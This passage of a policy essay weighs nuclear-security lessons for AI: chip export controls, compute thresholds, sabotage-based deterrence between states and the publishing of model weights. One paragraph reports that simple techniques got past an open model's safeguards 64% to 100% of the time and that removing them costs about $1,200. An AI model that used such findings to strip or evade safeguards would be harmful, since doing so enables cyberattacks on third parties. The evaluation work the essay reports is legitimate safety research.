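People also differ from engines in that they know about the backup. They may make less effort because they expect somebody else to deal with a problem, which Sagan calls *social shirking*. An organisation may also take more risks because it feels protected, which he calls *overcompensation*. He applies this idea to the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in 1986, managers at the company that made its booster rockets first supported a delay because cold might stiffen a rubber seal. They changed their minds when a NASA official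 reminded them that there was a second seal, but the cold stiffened both. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had attributed the decision to NASA's ordinary rules for accepting risk, but Sagan thought this did not explain why nobody pressed harder for a delay.

How much this matters for guards depends on numbers nobody has. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. The force does best with two guards, at 84%, and is useless with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed one assumption, so that each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then does best with five guards, at about 92%, and its chance of success never falls to zero. If the reduction is only 5%, five guards succeed 99% of the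 time.

Bunn adds reasons why larger guard forces might work better. Some guards at US nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned, and reinforcements might persuade them to stay. One traitor is a disaster when five guards face three attackers, but probably not when there are twenty guards. A larger force can also follow a two-person rule, under which nobody handles a critical task alone.

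Other engineers were sceptical too. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) thought Sagan's idea of redundancy had little relevance to guarding nuclear sites. In *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) agreed that backups rarely fail independently, but found that adding one still generally makes failure less likely.

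Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site that keeps hiring guards until people feel secure. When recruits could include infiltrators, security rose at first and then fell. Neither shirking nor overcompensation reduced security by itself, though shirking wasted money and made the infiltration problem worse. An earlier version of the paper shows that the decline depends heavily on the assumption that infiltration becomes twenty times as likely once the force exceeds its supervisors' capacity by a fifth. When supervision expanded along with the force, the problem largely disappeared. Sagan's warning is therefore best read as a reason to check and supervise recruits before adding more.

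Bunn also objected to measuring "effectiveness" without specifying the attacker. US regulators define a *design basis threat*, an attacking force of a stated size and capability that a site must be able to defeat, and test sites with mock attacks. This gives security planners a threshold, which a pure worst-case rule lacks. Like a safety engineer's risk threshold, it is a political choice that weighs what operators pay for protection against the risk the public bears from larger attacks.

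### The security dilemma and the sharing of locks

Rivals complicate the problem further because they see a state's precautions without knowing its intentions. In a *security dilemma*, one state's attempt to protect itself makes another less secure. The second state responds in kind, and both may end up in more danger even though neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is mildest when defending is easier than attacking and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

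Nuclear weapons often fail the second condition. A state may disperse its bombers and put its missiles on alert only to be sure it can retaliate, but it would do the same before striking first. Feaver recommended better missile defences partly because they would give a president more time to think during a crisis with North Korea. A rival could reasonably fear that the same defences would stop its retaliation after an American first strike.

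Each state still has an interest in preventing its rival's weapons from going off by accident. Sagan's chapter *More Will Be Worse* supports helping new nuclear states with secure storage, safer weapon designs and checks on personnel, but only if the help doesn't make those states more ready to use their weapons. He also expected some to refuse because they feared exposing their weaknesses to the United States.

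In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding examined when such help succeeds, using American cooperation with the Soviet Union, later Russia, and with China. According to Hatz's summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the outcome depended on the complexity of the technology and on trust. Officials can explain a simple method, such as a two-person rule, without revealing much. In December 1962, a Pentagon official disclosed the existence of the coded locks in a public speech that the Soviet government could read.

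Helping a rival build advanced locks is much harder, since the locks have to fit the electronics of a particular warhead. Engineers from the two countries must work closely, and each side may learn how the other's weapons work or how to disable them. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration declined to share the lock technology with China, partly out of concern that it would reveal too much about American weapons.

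General safety methods were thus easier to share than detailed security technology, but whether something was called safety or security mattered less than what sharing it would reveal. A complicated safety mechanism deep inside a warhead could be as sensitive as a lock. Even so, Qi and colleagues note that governments negotiated over nuclear safety and security separately, and that information-sharing rules developed differently for each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, now encourages safety and security specialists to work together more.

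### How far the analogy carries to AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Writers concerned with international competition turn to deterrence, arms control and nonproliferation. A newer and more optimistic group, concerned with domestic safety, turns to nuclear power, where regulators set risk thresholds and operators report incidents. Two people can therefore both appeal to "the nuclear precedent" and recommend quite different policies.

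AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons. It has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and inspectors can't count copies of software as they count warheads. Governments also have no shared experience like Hiroshima to make them agree about the danger. Many of the works Hatz reviewed consider an "IAEA for AI", and most of these stress its limitations, including the IAEA's own trouble enforcing its rules.

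Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, shows which past mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz's selection of works somewhat favours this conclusion, since it excludes writing that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or making recommendations. Even so, there are good examples of the first two uses. Stafford and colleagues combined the security dilemma with economic models of innovation races and found that investment in safety can increase risk if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. This is another case of overcompensation, but among rivals instead of within one organisation. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence to a race for superintelligence.

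In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. They doubt that a comparable AI agreement is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean. Soviet spies obtained secrets from even the Manhattan Project, so Ord concludes that a leading AI developer shouldn't count on a long head start to finish its safety work.

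The always/never dilemma applies less well to AI. A company can switch off a chatbot for a week and lose only customers and money, whereas a state that switches off its nuclear deterrent may invite an attack. The dilemma would apply fully to AI if armed forces came to depend on AI systems that had to keep working under attack.

Writers on AI have borrowed most directly from the physical control of nuclear materials. Sastry and colleagues compare advanced chips to the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track, since both are tangible and hard to make. They also point out that chips don't emit radiation that would help inspectors find them, and that publishing a trained model, which lets others use it without the hardware needed to train one, has no nuclear equivalent.

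## What should controls on computing power be for?

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Governments that worry mainly about rivals try to stop those rivals from getting the chips. Governments that worry mainly about accidents use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which developers must test their models and report to the public. A developer can also delay a large run until its safeguards are ready. These aims can conflict, because a country trying to outpace a rival has less reason to slow down for safety.

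### The November 2026 chip rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, had allowed these rentals. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the bureau concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network is not an export. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that by August 2026 the bureau was studying these rentals after a Chinese model, Kimi K3, drew attention to them.

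On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which is a kind of regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule consists mostly of two licence requirements, one of which covers remote access. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will supply a large volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. If it was already serving them, it has 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

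The other requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Stan (2026) explained in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports.

Some press accounts confused the restriction on remote access with the one on chip sales. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) located the data centres, rather than their customers, in the embargoed countries and applied the 90 days to pending chip sales. A subheading in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* limited the remote-access restriction to the five added countries, although the article itself was correct. That restriction depends on where the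 customer has its headquarters. It covers a data centre in Norway that rents thousands of chips to a Beijing company, but not one in Malaysia with only French customers. The Malaysian centre's supplier would still need a licence to ship the chips there.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. A bill described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* would extend export controls to some of this remote use.

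Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a "large volume" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. To stop operators from splitting a large cluster into small ones, the rule treats data centres that work together over a network as one. A Chinese company could still rent slightly less than the limit at each of several unconnected sites. This would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for running many copies of a finished one.

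The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using third countries to get around existing restrictions. The text of the rule is blunter. It aims to undermine the ability of companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Its examples of the danger include better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, all of which require a hostile user. This is what security analysts call denial, and neither licence requirement depends on how carefully the customer tests its models.

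### How many chips reach China anyway

Grunewald (2026) estimates that renting abroad and smuggling together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). The total is uncertain because smuggling goes unreported, but several individual cases are large.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but it hasn't said how many were in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. By comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have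 entered mainland China since Washington began allowing those sales in December 2025.

In another case, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling servers. A firm in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of them. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres have a total capacity of only a few hundred megawatts. This evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that the servers are not in Thailand.

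Nanos and colleagues, of the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. Most of their data is private, but they also use public trade statistics. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports that Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure.

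The gap proves that a lot of trade is indirect, but not that it is smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the units are AI servers from the average price of those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia, which is about $350,000 to $450,000. That is far too much for an ordinary server, so their inference is reasonable, though it doesn't establish the number of chips.

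The controls' effect on Chinese AI is harder to judge. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the officials who wrote the 2022 rules underestimated how far developers could get by using more of the weaker chips, and relied too heavily on limiting the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia designed the H800 with slower connections to meet those limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. Still, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. His account and similar complaints from other Chinese developers suggest that the controls do slow them down.

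China was already developing its chip industry before the controls began. It set up a state fund for the industry in 2014, and in July 2022, three months before the controls, the analysis firm TechInsights found a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. Critics argue that the controls spurred Chinese industry to catch up, and often cite the Huawei phone that appeared in September 2023 with an advanced 7-nanometre processor from the same manufacturer. The controls may have added urgency and money to China's existing effort.

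The November rule had some effect within weeks. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. We don't yet know whether Chinese developers will find other suppliers.

### Denial or dependence

The Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its controls on sales ten months before it restricted renting. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell H200s to China, and it now considers each application individually. Conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold in the United States and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

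Supporters of such sales want China to remain dependent on American technology. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that American companies competing abroad hold back Chinese rivals. He has an obvious commercial interest in this, but security scholars have a version of the argument that is independent of Nvidia's interests. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observed that a state controlling the hub of a global network can cut others off from it or watch what they do there. Washington has a chance to do both when Chinese companies rent American chips from a data centre in Malaysia, but not when they use chips smuggled into Shenzhen.

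Those who favour denial reply that the chips are useful to China in the meantime. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that H200 sales give China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have, and so a better chance of building frontier models. If Beijing means to replace American chips as soon as it can, selling to it gives the United States little lasting influence. The two sides disagree mainly about whether denial would speed up that replacement. If Grunewald is right, only about 40,000 H200s have entered China under the new policy, so legal sales have not yet created much dependence. Strict licence conditions could explain the low number as easily as Chinese reluctance to buy.

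The dispute also divided the US government. In a highly unusual step, the bureau's press release attributed the November rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. TechSpot reported that Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to protect relations with China.

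### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that denial alone won't keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They ask what a state would do if it saw a rival about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The rival might gain an overwhelming military advantage if it kept control of the system, and everyone might suffer if it didn't. Either way, the state would have good reason to sabotage the project.

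A government could respond to a rival's sudden bid for AI dominance by spying, then covertly corrupting the rival's training runs, then openly hacking its data centres or power supply, and finally bombing them. Since every government can expect this response, none has much to gain from making such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already roughly describes relations between the major powers. To make it more stable, they recommend building data centres away from cities, being explicit about how a conflict would escalate, and allowing inspections. They also want governments to track advanced chips as they track nuclear material, chiefly to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states.

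In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubt that MAIM is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state can wait until missiles land and still retaliate, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, based on a guess about how far a rival's research has progressed, and be confident that the attack will work. A state that expects such an attack can also bury or disperse its data centres.

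Making that guess would be difficult. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could miss a breakthrough that needed little hardware or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one. The red line is also hard to place. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improve AI with little human involvement. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a state waiting for this to begin might have too little time to respond, and that the red lines therefore need to come earlier. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), partly by arguing that the alternatives are worse.

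That defence may be right about the alternatives, but it doesn't make the threat work. MAIM also fits badly with chip denial, because it requires states to know roughly where their rivals' chips are, while denial gives companies a reason to hide them. If Nvidia's own auditors couldn't at first find 50,000 of a customer's chips, a foreign intelligence service could easily miss some too.

### Compute thresholds in law

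The EU and California instead let companies train models of any size but give extra duties to the developers of the largest ones. Their thresholds count the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ operations (a guideline) | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
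| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ | Publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | More than 10²⁶, and annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |

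In the EU, using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The company can try to rebut it, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable. California has no comparable way to add or remove a single model, but a state agency must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

These thresholds measure total computation, whereas the US chip rule measures a rate. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million units of processing performance is a peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that peak, a data centre at the limit would need about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach California's. (Using 8-bit operations would roughly halve both times.) The United States therefore restricts clusters so small that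 they could not train in any practical time a model that SB 53 would cover. A low limit makes sense against customers who might combine several clusters or use them to run models trained elsewhere. It would make less sense as a trigger for safety paperwork, since it would apply to many developers whose models pose little danger.

The main objection to the legal thresholds is that computation is a poor proxy for hazard. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship is uncertain and keeps changing. Training DeepSeek's V3, for example, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion words or word fragments), a third of the EU's threshold. Yet R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and coding.

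Better methods also keep lowering the computation needed for a given result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the amount halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would then exclude models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept most of these limitations in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but they defend computation as a first filter. Developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas tests require a finished model. Regulators can then use those tests to decide which models need more attention. This seems a good answer where the threshold only triggers duties, because if it catches a harmless model, the company just has to write some unnecessary reports. Computation is a less reliable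 proxy for denying chips to a country, because a government refused chips will look for whatever the threshold doesn't measure, as Chinese developers did after 2022.

### A six-week delay

A developer can also use its control over computing power to slow itself down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, until January, before starting the main training run for its next model. The company would use the time to improve its security and alignment work. He said no particular incident had led to the decision.

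The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. This is plausible, since other companies are still training their models and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. However, the estimate doesn't cover how well prepared Anthropic will be for those capabilities. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if they arrived almost as soon. The delay would be worth more if competitors also waited, but they have little reason to do so while they fear falling behind.

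### Does denial buy time for safety?

Amodei has long argued that denying China computing power can give developers that time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he proposed using export controls to create a "security buffer", a lead over China that democracies could use in part to understand their models. The opposing worry is that denial makes China more determined to win and both countries less willing to slow down, a form of the security dilemma.

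*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a model that helps to show what this disagreement depends on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins safely, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

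Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses precaution s, the other team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. Or it can cut its own precautions to just under s − Δ and win, which is worth almost s − Δ. It will accept defeat as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity, without provoking its rival into cutting corners to overtake it. If it takes precautions at that level, the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, or zero once Δ is at least as large as e. Denial is meant to increase Δ, but it may also increase e. The invented numbers below show how the two effects combine.

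| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before denial | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Denial widens the lead and enmity stays the same | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Denial widens the lead and enmity rises slightly | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Denial widens the lead and enmity rises sharply | 0.3 | 0.9 | 67% |
| Smuggling keeps the lead the same and enmity rises slightly | 0.2 | 0.6 | 67% |

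In this model, denial reduces the risk only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. The evidence on smuggling is important because controls that leak badly could anger a rival without slowing it down much, which would increase the risk. Nobody has good measurements of the lead or enmity, so the model can't be used to determine whether the November rule was wise.

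Its result also depends on what the teams know. Take two teams with e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If neither knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know both capabilities, the average chance rises to 67%, because teams that find they are nearly level sharply cut their precautions. This is a difficulty for MAIM, which relies on rivals watching each other closely. But the teams in the model can't sabotage one another or make agreements, and observation might be more useful if they could.

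The model also assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for safety. A real company might use it to improve its product, and a government might use it to gain a larger military advantage. Δ is also the gap between the two leading teams, whoever they are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors. Denying chips to China doesn't widen the gaps between these three American companies, so even a perfectly enforced export rule would leave each of them with much the same reason to hurry.

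## Should model weights be published?

A government can refuse to sell another country the chips for training a leading AI model, but people there can still download a finished one if its developer publishes the weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, retrain it and pass on the altered copy. Z.ai, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs private and sell access over the internet. "Anyone" is a slight exaggeration, since the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

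### Arguments from both traditions

Neither tradition gives a single answer.

| | For publishing | Against publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Security lens | Rivals will publish anyway, and allies will build on whatever they can get | Nobody can undo a release, and hostile users can remove the safeguards |
| Safety lens | Outsiders can inspect the model, and no single company's failure disables it everywhere | Nobody can recall a faulty model, keep track of its versions or monitor its use |

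A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Security analysts worry because an attacker can strip out the safeguards and run the model in private. Safety engineers have reason to worry even without attackers. A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes can trace the cars and recall them, but the developer of an open model can't trace the copies, and some of them will have new faults that other people introduced.

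The security argument for publishing is largely about allies. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and of the 40 that disclose how they were built, 23 use an existing open-weight model for at least part of the work. If American companies don't supply such models, these governments will probably use Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses this argument to oppose US rules that penalise open models. The European think tank CFG is less enthusiastic about the benefits for allies, because a country that adopts Chinese models uncritically only replaces one dependency with another.

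Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with more than 200 signatories, argues that publishing weights improves safety because outsiders can examine an open model and fix its weaknesses, whereas a few closed models create "single points of failure". The letter is right about inspection, since some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires the weights. But fixing a model is harder than fixing open-source software, because attackers will keep the old version after developers release a corrected one.

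The argument about single points of failure is partly right, since open weights protect customers from a supplier that shuts down or raises its prices. But they don't protect against common-mode failure, because everyone who downloads a model also gets its flaws.

An episode in June 2026 supports both sides. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The shutdown showed that Anthropic could recall a model immediately. It also showed foreign governments that a letter from Washington could cut off their access, which wouldn't have happened if they had been running downloaded weights.

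### How far open models trail

Withholding weights achieves little if someone else soon publishes an equally good model. AISI estimated how long this takes for cyber capabilities. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a program does. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

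AISI also had models attempt a complete attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI concluded that leading open models trail closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

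That range makes V4-Pro look slightly better than it is. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that wasn't among the best of its time. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and its networks had no defenders. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

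The US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to a February model in cyber capability, though its overall ability was closer to that of a December 2025 model. Open models' lag in cyber capability has shortened, although in 2024 Withers suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might make open models fall further behind.

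A shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller difference in ability. In April 2026, after the February models and before GLM-5.2, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. AISI cautioned that its results didn't show whether open models would soon make the same jump.

### GLM-5.3

One of the two models behind the April jump was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could build working cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within a few months, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close to matching Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and had specifically trained it to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test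 and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen quoted an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

Anthropic published its own tests a month after the weights came out, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). Vonk (2026) gives the main results in *Open weights, no brakes*:

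| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Building a complete attack on a known browser flaw | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Taking full control of open-source programs (100 tasks) | 4% | 6% |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and an older Claude model scored zero on the open-source programs, which Anthropic took as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. Four successes against none is weak evidence for that, but GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview on the larger browser test.

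Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it had an interest in this finding. However, CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can benefit from it too.

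The best-known reply came from Nathan Lambert, a signatory of the industry letter who writes the newsletter Interconnects. On 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This counts against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer.

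Lambert was less confident by the end of the month. After a series of disclosures of critical software flaws that people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, which describes Black October as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. A surge in disclosures is ambiguous evidence, however, because it may partly reflect defenders using the same models to find and report flaws. Lambert thought the strain on emergency response teams looked like "the system working".

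The security researcher Joshua Saxe had argued in July that defenders have the advantage. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) observes that they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Attackers had also been able to write convincing scam messages with AI for several years without transforming their operations. These are good reasons to expect defenders to win eventually, but they are less reassuring about the months before a hospital or a small town installs the necessary updates.

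### The marginal-risk test

Much of this evidence is hard to interpret without knowing what attackers could have done anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an open model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. The table shows the paper's six-step test applied to building cyberattacks with GLM-5.3.

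| Step | GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Criminals who can't build an attack themselves use the model to do it |
| Assess the risk without open models | Skilled teams can already break into almost any organisation |
| Assess existing defences | Software makers fix flaws, and AI companies monitor users of their closed models |
| Look for evidence of added risk | The model nearly matches one that Anthropic withheld, and its safeguards are weak, but nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to it by early October |
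| Consider how easily people can defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the same model to find flaws, but fixes take time to reach everyone |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | The tests took place in isolated systems, and attackers rarely reveal their tools |

Whether model weights should be published depends on the attacker. A well-funded intelligence service gains little from GLM-5.3, since it already employs people who can do this work. A moderately skilled criminal gains more, because closed models with similar abilities either refuse to help or are unavailable to the public. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. That was reasonable for the models of the time, but it doesn't apply to GLM-5.3.

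They also found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of the steps, often the comparison with existing tools. The test is a useful corrective to alarming demonstrations in which a model produces something anyone could have found online. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* similarly asks whether restricting access to one supplier of closed models controls a capability or only makes some people look for it elsewhere.

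The marginal risk test has a weakness when several developers use it. Suppose five of them plan to publish equally capable models one month apart. The first release makes the capability public a month sooner, and the other four add almost nothing. Each developer can truthfully say its own release made little difference. Yet if all five had held back, the capability wouldn't have become public. Marginal risk is therefore a fair test of one company's decision when its rivals' decisions are fixed, but a poor basis for a rule that would apply to all of them.

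The argument that rivals will publish anyway has the same difficulty. Chinese developers' releases are nearly fixed from the United States' position, because an American law can't bind those developers, but an agreement that included China could change what they release.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

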